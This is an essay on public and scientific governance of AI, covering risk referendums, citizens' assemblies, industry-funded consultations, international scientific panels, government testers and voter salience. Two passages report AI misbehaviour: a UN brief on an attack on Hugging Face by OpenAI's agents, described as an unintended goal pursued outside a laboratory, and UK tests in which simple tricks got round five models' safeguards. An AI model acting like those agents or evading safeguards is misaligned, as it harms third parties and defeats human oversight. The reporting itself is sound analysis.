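Suppose a company wants to train a system that could greatly speed up medical research, but experts estimate a 1% chance that it would cause a global catastrophe. The government holds a referendum on whether to allow the training.

Brennan would expect voters to do badly. People find small probabilities hard to compare, and wording can change their choices. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain option. A campaign about a "99% safe" cure for cancer might therefore win where one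 about a 1% chance of disaster would lose. But later experiments found that this kind of framing also influenced doctors, so leaving the vote to professionals wouldn't remove the problem.

Voters in this referendum must also judge how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good success would be, and experts have no special authority on that question. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, *B* the benefit of success and *L* the loss in a catastrophe. Training is worth the risk only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which means that *p* must be below *B*/(*B* + *L*). Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as success would be good can accept a risk of up to about 2%, while someone who thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad can accept only about 0.1%. If the risk lies between those two figures, the first person would vote yes and the second would vote no, without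 either making a factual mistake.

The company is in a different position from both because it would keep much of the profit from success but bear only a fraction of the worldwide loss. If the worst outcome for its owners was ten times as bad as success was good, they could rationally accept a risk of it of up to 9%. Its executives would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, which gives them some reason to be careful. Still, this difference is why even a competent and honest company shouldn't make the decision alone.

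The decision becomes harder if some experts put the risk at 0.1% and others at 10%. A voter whose limit is 2% then has to choose which experts to believe, which is what ordinary voters are least equipped to do. A "no" vote also wouldn't remove the danger if a company abroad could train the same system, so the relevant figure is how much the vote would reduce the risk.

It makes sense for the public to set the limit on risk and for specialists to judge whether a system meets it. Regulators of other hazards already use such limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has treated a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death as the most that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public. Engineers can estimate a site's risk from decades of accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. A yes-or-no referendum is a poor way to set a limit because it doesn't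 show how much risk people would accept.

### How assemblies and deliberative polls work

A citizens' assembly is meant to produce a decision that is both informed and publicly legitimate. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on public consent to the use of data, describes the usual design. Organisers invite a large random sample of the population. A second lottery among those who accept picks a group that matches the population on characteristics such as age, gender and income. A full assembly has about 100 members and meets for about 20 days. Members hear evidence from experts with different views, question them, discuss the issue in small groups with trained facilitators, and agree on recommendations.

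Citizens' assemblies answer some of Brennan's complaint. Rational ignorance is less of a problem in an assembly of 100, because each member has real influence, paid time and access to experts. Brennan himself includes a similar lottery among the possible forms of epistocracy, in which only a randomly chosen group can vote, and only after studying the issues. Selection by lottery also gives everyone an equal chance of taking part, which a knowledge test does not.

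The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to measure how deliberation affects opinion. Researchers first survey a random sample. Participants then read a balanced briefing, discuss it in small groups, question a panel of experts and answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating. If only the participants change their minds, the cause is probably the deliberation rather than the week's news. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought about 500 American voters together for a weekend in Dallas, and Democrats and Republicans moved closer on most of the issues where they had been furthest apart. This partly answers the fear of polarisation, although the result applies only to those who took part.

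A deliberative poll can show that opinions changed but can't prove that they improved, because people might have learned something or followed a slant in the briefing.

### Public exercises on AI

In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center at the technical university in Lausanne held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland, which its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in unusual detail. Organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people completed a questionnaire. Of these, 177 volunteered to take part for four days, about 2.5% of those invited. A weighted lottery, with some replacements for people who dropped out, produced a group of 40. Among the volunteers, 49% had a university-level education, compared with 44% of all respondents, and 7% were on the political right, compared with 11%. The lottery partly corrected for politics and overcorrected for education,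 but it couldn't correct for self-selection, because all the participants were willing to spend two weekends discussing AI.

The participants set their own agenda. They narrowed eight groups of issues to five and made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent audit body, a label for human-made work and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. None of the proposals dealt directly with losing control of powerful AI, although 63% of people in the earlier survey had said this worried them very much.

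The briefing may be part of the reason. The main speaker, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, was one of the organisers. His opening talk covered the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Participants also heard from two members of parliament and from Olga Baranova of the Swiss association CH++. Among other things, the participants proposed long-term public funding of AI research, and they listed EPFL first among their examples.

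This doesn't show that Salathé steered them, and Swiss citizens have good reasons of their own to support Swiss universities. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who have heard only a few experts can't easily notice what those experts left out. On average, participants also said their view of AI was more favourable by the end. This change would be easier to interpret if a second organisation had chosen the speakers.

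The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that help make decisions on jobs, housing and health care. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. Because the Colorado sample was small, its margin of error was about 14 percentage points on any single answer.

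Governor Jared Polis had asked business, education and consumer-rights advocates to end a two-year dispute over Colorado's AI law. According to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*, the advocates agreed on a plan to replace the law's rules before the rules were due to take effect in June 2026. These organised groups took part in negotiating the changes, whereas the Stanford participants had only given their opinion.

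California's state government runs its own consultation programme, Engaged California. According to *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, the programme began with a pilot on recovery from the Los Angeles fires, which gathered thousands of contributions and led to 19 recommendations. In May 2026 the state invited all Californians to describe online how AI was affecting their work and what the government should do. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* reports plans for a smaller, representative group to hold live discussions later in the year. The open stage attracts whoever is most interested, so its results deserve different weight from those of the representative group. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a bill, AB 2103, that would make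 the programme permanent.

About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries met for three sessions over three months in a panel on democratic resilience, which covered AI along with social media, education and inequality. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which the Commission said would "inform" its work. With so many topics in three sessions, the members can't have discussed any of them in much depth.

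Earlier European panels had even less influence over specific decisions. Democracy Technologies (2024) reports that 60 Belgians chosen by lot met during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU. The organisers asked them for a general vision of AI in Europe, although the European Parliament was a few weeks from its final debate on the AI Act. In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI alongside the government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The panel's 11 members attended public events around the summit. They asked, among other things, for citizens to have a larger part in governing AI, but the governments at the summit had no duty to reply.

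### Consultations that AI companies pay for

AI companies have more money for consultation than most public bodies, and have used it to reach far more people. In 2022, more than 6,300 people from 32 countries deliberated about bullying in virtual reality in a forum Meta worked on with Stanford, according to Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. Meta then held two forums on generative AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the first. A later forum on AI wearables involved 300 Americans and 250 Indians, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*.

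In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum on AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 participants from the United States and India met on an AI-assisted online platform. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance, and some also answered participants' questions. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if the agents had privacy safeguards and the user had to approve the final action.

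That is useful advice on designing a product. But according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users saw the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will build agents, and leave only the details open. Outside experts can make the briefing fair, but the questions remain just as narrow. Meta also did not commit to any particular change in response. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the findings underscored the importance of her company's existing priorities. An exercise that confirms what a sponsor already planned tells us little about whether the public can influence the sponsor's decisions.

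Anthropic went further in 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system, then trained a model on the results. The public's principles overlapped with the company's own by about half, and Landemore notes that the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude models. But in January 2026 it published a new constitution written by a small internal team, with advice from outside experts and the model itself.

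OpenAI's record is similar. In 2023 it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never led to anything close to what OpenAI could do with its reach. These companies have shown that large consultations are technically possible, but they have kept the power to ignore the results. There is no sign that a public consultation has stopped any of them from training or releasing a model.

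### Whether anyone has to act

Ordinary public consultations have the same weakness. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI policy and found that much of what people said never reached the policy. An assembly produces a clearer message than separate comments, but a government can still ignore it.

Experience outside AI suggests that what authorities commit to beforehand makes a large difference. In the late 1990s Texas regulators required electricity companies to consult their customers, and several companies used Fishkin's deliberative polls. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, which helped persuade companies and legislators to invest in wind power. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 citizens on climate policy "without filter", then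 weakened or dropped many of them. The citizens rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10. Macron's public promise was evidently not enough, whereas the Texas companies had to satisfy a regulator.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Kevin Frazier, 2026) proposes a way to give an AI assembly real force in the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. A company that ignored all three would have to give up federal contracts that required a model to follow one. The weakness is instead in the stages before the council chooses, because government and industry experts would write its three-month training course and AI companies would be among the main sources of the constitutions. Members could choose only from the constitutions presented to them, since Frazier does not want them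 to write their own.

The more power an assembly has, the more it matters that most people aren't in it. Landemore's recent book *Politics Without Politicians* proposes replacing elected politicians with people chosen by lot. The Nation's review of the book, *Can We Save Democracy?*, objects that this would disempower ordinary citizens just as much as politicians. Citizens who weren't chosen would be unable to vote the members out. There is also little public demand so far for a binding assembly on AI. A British petition for one, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures.

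Ireland has combined a citizens' assembly with a national vote. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has now recommended an assembly on AI. The abortion process took about a year and a half from the assembly's first meeting to the referendum. That may be quick for a constitutional reform, but an AI company can release several new models in that time.

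## Scientific advisory bodies and their independence

Members of citizens' assemblies, like most ministers and legislators, learn what AI can do mainly from the people who brief them. In the Swiss assembly, the main speaker was also one of the organisers. Since 2023, governments have set up several scientific bodies that ought to be more neutral, but they do different jobs, and some depend heavily on the companies or governments whose decisions they inform.

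### Assessing, advising, testing and regulating

AI needs the same four jobs that separate groups do for a new medicine. Reviewers gather the published trials and work out what they show together. A committee of doctors advises the regulator on whether to approve the drug. Laboratories test it. The regulator decides whether to approve it, and can order it off the market if it turns out to be harmful. A body that does one of these jobs well may be unable to do the others. The United Nations' AI panel, for example, assesses existing research, so it can't inspect an unreleased model or delay its release.

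In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. compared the different ways scientists can advise to the ways a local might answer a visitor who asks where to eat. An advocate recommends one restaurant, while an honest broker hands over a guide to all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose. A "science arbiter" answers only factual questions, such as which places are open. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to disguised advocacy, such as telling politicians that the evidence requires a policy when the choice also depends on their values.

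Facts can settle a dispute when people want the same outcome. In Pielke's example of an approaching tornado, everyone in the building wants to survive, so they only need to know where it is heading. In his other example, abortion, more facts rarely settle the argument because the two sides want different things. AI raises both kinds of question. Whether a model can break into a bank is a factual question, but how much risk people should accept for faster medical research is a question of values. If the public is to set the limit on risk and specialists are to judge whether a system meets it, the specialists must be clear about which question they are answering.

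### What AI bodies have copied from the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, is the usual model for a global scientific assessment. It does no research of its own. Governments agree on the outline of a report, then hundreds of unpaid scientists read the published studies and write the report. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then go through the short summary for policymakers line by line, with authors in the room to make sure it still matches the full report. A whole cycle takes six to seven years, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Tony Oweke, who represented the bloc of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations.

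Governments that have approved a summary line by line can't easily dispute it at the next climate conference. Line-by-line approval also lets them remove material. In 2014 they removed figures that compared the emissions of richer and poorer groups of countries, a sensitive subject in the treaty negotiations.

The AI bodies have copied the IPCC's international membership, reliance on existing research and refusal to recommend policies. They have dropped the requirement for government approval and shortened the timetable, for good reason. An assessment that began when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and took as long as the IPCC's would only now be nearing publication.

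Access to data is a harder problem. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without asking an oil company, but AI companies hold much of the information an assessor most needs, such as how they trained a model and how it behaved in internal tests. A panel that only reviews existing research depends on what the companies chose to publish or let others study.

### The International AI Safety Report

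The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where world leaders asked for a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. Bengio and colleagues send early drafts to outside specialists, and a later one to government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition. The companies could comment on passages about their own products, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

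Neither companies nor governments can rewrite the International AI Safety Report. The British government is still closely involved. It owns the copyright, and staff of its AI Security Institute run the secretariat together with Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. China nominated a member of the advisory panel for 2026, but the United States did not.

The contributors don't claim to agree on everything. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, but it does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor, including him. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. The report treats a plateau, continued growth at the current rate and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible up to 2030. This is fair to each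 camp, but a minister deciding how large a regulator to build also needs to know how likely each outcome is. The 2026 edition partly meets this need by using scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the report's scope. The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the second concentrates on risks that arise in the most capable systems. They argue that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN panel can cover the rest. This division of labour is sensible, but it isn't a purely scientific decision. Annenberg's American respondents expected harm to personal privacy more than any other effect of AI, and a minister who read only the second edition would learn little about it.

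Even an annual report dates quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By early May, METR had credited Anthropic's Mythos preview with tasks of just over three hours. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for firm evidence may act too late.

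### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, which an earlier draft (United Nations, 2025) had only encouraged. Each year they produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, and they can add shorter briefs. Military AI is outside their remit, so they can't assess some of the technology's most dangerous uses.

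More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* states that the posts are unpaid. Secretary-General António Guterres nominated 40 people, and the General Assembly approved all 40 on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

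The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records how member states explained their positions on the panel. The American representative objected to the UN's role, calling the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to one expert, nominated by Russia, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

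The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel (2026) found that AI's capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15%. It concluded that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

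Briefs allow the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to react sooner. Its first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was published on 21 September and covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. The brief explains that researchers had long identified three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal that its makers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel distinguished what had happened from what might happen later, and did not predict a severe loss of control. It worked much faster than the IPCC does, though Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

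At the launch of the July report, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the panel, replied that recommendations were not their job. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Bengio said that making them would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

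In Pielke's terms, this was a science arbiter's answer. An honest broker could have compared the costs of an international inspectorate, national licensing and voluntary testing, and the risks each would miss. The panel leaves such choices to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other groups that lasts at most two days a year. That is too little time to design an inspectorate, and no other UN body has the task of comparing the options.

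Evidence and advocacy are also harder to separate than Bengio and Ressa suggested. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026) described the panel as calling for stronger independent evaluation and common standards, which are policies. Bengio also signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against building superintelligence. He did so openly and in his own name, but someone who opposes such a ban may still be slower to trust an assessment that he chairs.

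He chairs both of the main international assessments. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, two of the senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, are also members of the UN panel. Two assessments are a better check on each other when different people lead them, because they are less likely to make the same errors.

### Testers, and who gives them access

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, runs experiments on AI models, sometimes before release, which a panel that only reads research can't do. But it has no legal power to demand access, so companies decide whether and when it can test a model, and with which safeguards switched off. In April 2024, months after companies had promised at Bletchley to cooperate, Politico reported that most of the leading ones had still not given the institute access before release.

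A tester that depends on developers' goodwill may be careful about what it publishes. In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute released results for five leading models, identified only by colour names. It reported that simple tricks could get round the safeguards of all five, but did not name the companies that made them. The results were useful evidence about the industry but did not help people choose a product. The institute has since published results for named models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it tested jointly with its American counterpart.

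The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Under its new remit, it is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government, develops voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with companies to test their models. It concentrates on demonstrable dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also evaluates foreign systems. The Commerce Department also asked it to guard against "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments, which is a normal task for a commerce department but an awkward one for a neutral tester.

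In September 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. This was a government agency rating its own country's products above a rival's, but outsiders can check the result. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), so the centre could test them without permission and anyone can repeat the test. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with a model the company has never released. The evidence that the public can check most easily is therefore about open models, which are not always the most capable.

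The European Union has gone furthest in giving independent experts some legal power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission chooses a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who are independent of any company that provides AI. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents from the company, have experts examine the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information on its behalf, which helps it get the evidence it needs to send an alert.

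The experts can start this process, but Commission officials decide whether to continue it. An official who feared a trade dispute with Washington could read an alert and do nothing. A testing body needs the law's help to stop depending on companies, but that help makes it depend more on a government. Fixed terms for testers and a legal right to publish their results without a minister's approval would help.

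### A science council of company leaders

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the US president rather than publishing neutral assessments. The first 13 members Donald Trump named, in March 2026, included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Sergey Brin of Google and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The physicist John Martinis, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2025, was the only one of them known mainly for scientific research. The council's co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser.

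The council's members know a great deal about computing, and any president would want to hear from them. But several lead companies that would gain or lose billions of dollars from AI policy, and none is known mainly for studying AI's risks to the public. A president can choose whomever he likes, so the membership reflects what he wants to hear more than what scientists think. The council's support for an AI policy is best treated as the view of an industry.

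### The case against the UN panel's independence

A week after the UN panel's preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether the panel was as independent as its name suggests. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) stressed that they had no evidence of capture, but objected that the panel had given outsiders no way to rule it out.

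The panel has a good answer to the question of whether governments could filter its findings as they do the IPCC's summaries. Its FAQ states that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The preliminary report adds that each member has promised not to take instructions from any government, and that the UN University staff who helped with the drafting answered to the panel on matters of content. But governments have subtler means of influence. Guterres chose the list of members, and the panel's secretariat is in a UN office with its own policies on AI, which, according to Oweke, member states had not wanted. The General Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms in 2027, so members who want the panel to survive have a reason not to offend too many governments.

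The UN panel is weaker on independence from industry. Oweke notes that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Four members are too few to control the panel, and excluding everyone from industry would remove people who know how companies build these systems. But the panel has not published individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues compare the panel with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, and with the IPCC, which keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions.

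The critics' own article shows how little effort disclosure takes. It ends with a note that Virginia Dignum served on the UN body that first proposed the panel, and that Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has itself received money from the Omidyar Network.

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, however, Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on". These descriptions differ slightly, and neither shows who disagreed about what. If half the members put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and half at 10%, all 40 could still sign a statement that the risk was real. The IPCC partly addresses this problem with a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

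Before governments agreed on the panel's terms, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed notes of dissent and a council that could amend the text by a two-thirds majority. The resolution includes neither. Oweke writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel to make its own. It was probably wise to leave out the council, which would have let politics back into the text, but notes of dissent don't carry that risk.

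The hardest criticism to answer is that the panel relies heavily on benchmark scores and other figures from AI developers or people close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel can't do without these figures, because hardly any others exist for the newest models, but it could mark which findings nobody outside the developer has checked. Using university research wouldn't fully solve the problem, because companies pay for much academic research on AI.

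Tucker and colleagues think that the panel gives too much space to catastrophic risk and too little to the harms of existing systems. This is less convincing, since the report covers the economy, human rights, children and culture as well as security, but they are right that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics. McNeil (2026) goes further in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, arguing that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is itself political, however carefully the panel weighs the evidence afterwards. Any panel has to make such choices, and it can explain why it made them.

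The panel doesn't appear to have replied to these critics directly. In its September statement, it repeated that the UN does not approve its findings, which answers the objection it was already best able to answer. It did not address members' interests or how the panel settles disagreements.

### Whether an assessment has changed a policy

A government that acts after reading a scientific report might have acted anyway. Better evidence of the report's influence would be a draft law that, after the report came out, changed in the direction the scientists had suggested.

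In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier AI models, and asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to study the subject. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured making companies disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents. At the time, SB 53, a new bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July Wiener added requirements on disclosure and incident reporting, which he said were based on the experts' report, and Newsom signed the bill in September.

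The order of events makes it likely that the report affected the law. But the report included policy advice as well as an assessment, and it was written for a governor who had vetoed one bill and needed another he could sign. A panel that makes no recommendations and has no such client can't count on having the same influence.

The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, about two weeks before the Paris summit it was prepared for, but had little effect there. US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration. Many of the leaders had come to talk about investment, so none of them had to show that the scientists were wrong.

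Governments can also act forcefully without waiting for a scientific panel. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, and the suspension lasted 18 days. Tucker and colleagues point out that officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion rather than through any process set out in law.

It is too early to judge the UN panel's influence. In September, the month of its brief on the Hugging Face attack, Trump brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to create an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports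 that the summit formally called on governments to begin discussions. Guterres will not be in office to press them, because his term ends in December.

At the July launch, Ressa was asked what the panel would do if governments and companies ignored it. Speaking for herself and not as co-chair, she said it would then be up to each country's citizens, which was why they needed the facts too.

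## How concern about AI becomes a reason to vote

Voters can punish a government for ignoring scientific advice, but only if they care enough about the subject for it to affect their vote. Many American voters support regulating AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, seven in ten preferred a candidate who wanted guardrails on AI to one who wanted to press ahead, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

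These answers show which side people take on AI, but not how much weight they give it when they choose a candidate, which is called issue salience. If all of those seven in ten voted only on the price of groceries, a candidate could oppose every guardrail without losing any of their votes.

Suppose a voter compares candidates A and B on each issue. Let *d* be how much better A's position suits the voter than B's (negative if B's is better), and let *w* be the weight the voter gives the issue. The voter chooses A if the sum of *w* × *d* over all the issues is positive. Say A is better on AI by 5 points and B is better on prices by 2, and the voter gives AI a weight of 1 and prices a weight of 4. The total is 5 − 8 = −3, so the voter chooses B. If the weight on AI rises to 2, the total becomes 10 − 8 = 2 and the voter chooses A, although the voter's opinion about AI hasn't changed. If both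 candidates promise the same AI rules, *d* for AI is zero, and AI can't affect the choice however much the voter cares about it.

### Quiet and loud politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper used corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan to explain how an issue's salience affects business influence. Takeover rules help determine whether managers keep their jobs when an outsider wants to buy the firm, but few voters pay attention to these rules. Culpepper found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in government.

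Legislators had little reason to master a technical subject that won no votes, so they relied on managers for expertise. Business groups lobbied steadily, and much of the detail came from small working groups or voluntary codes that their representatives helped to write. Executive pay drew more public attention because it made voters angry. Politicians who sided with managers on pay could lose votes, and technical expertise counted for less, so governments were more willing to intervene.

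Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects something similar for AI. He told reporters after the midterms that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters much more than they feared pro-AI campaign money, according to NDTV Profit. He has an interest in lawmakers believing this, but Culpepper's theory would predict the same for an issue that voters are watching.

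Voters may be watching only part of AI policy. A proposal to build a data centre beside a housing estate can fill a town hall, but hardly anyone outside the field follows debates about how much computing power a model should use before a safety law covers it. Companies could lose the dispute over the data centre and still have most of the influence over the safety law's threshold.

### Three ways to measure salience

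The strictest way to measure salience is to ask people for the single most important issue. In a national poll in July 2026, 28% of likely voters named threats to democracy, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). That left 16% for all other issues. The economy had been at 38% a month earlier, and people probably hadn't stopped caring about it since. Because respondents can give only one answer, an issue's share falls when people become more worried about something else, and the results don't distinguish voters who rank AI second from those who never think about it.

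Pollsters can instead let people choose several priorities. In Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025), registered voters picked from a list the five most important things for the president and Congress to focus on. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) let people name up to five in their own words. A list reminds people of issues they might not have thought of, so it tends to favour newer subjects such as AI.

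The share of voters who count AI as a factor in their vote is highest when pollsters ask them to rate each issue separately. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their vote, which put it 11th out of 16 issues. Voters could give any number of issues this rating, and the percentages add up to 823, so the average voter gave it to about eight of the 16. In a May survey by Napolitan News (2026), 71% said candidates' views on data centres were at least somewhat important to their vote.

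The share of voters who say data centres influence their vote depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an experiment in a poll of 1,952 registered voters, which TrueDot.ai conducted at the end of October and OpenAI paid for. The pollsters asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put a follow-up question only to those who said yes. Of everyone in that second half, 33% said data centres had influenced them.

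OpenAI would benefit from a low figure, but respondents were randomly assigned to a version of the question, so the 24-point gap can't come from a difference between the two groups. Many people will say an issue mattered somewhat when the question assumes that it did. In the same survey, only 3% named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th out of 15 issues.

The single-answer question gives a rough idea of how many people might vote on AI alone, while the ratings show how many might think a little worse of a candidate who disagreed with them about it. Because these questions measure different things, comparing 3% in one poll with 56% in another doesn't show that opinion has changed.

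### From a local quarrel to a national issue

At the start of 2026, most Americans didn't expect data centres to matter much in the November elections. Viral Trends Report (2026) reports that when pollsters asked people to rank up to three top issues facing the country, data-centre construction came last. About 17% of Americans thought it would play a role in the elections, compared with 30% of those living within a mile of a data centre. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist in Michigan, said the only people "particularly exercised" were those dealing with data centres in their own communities.

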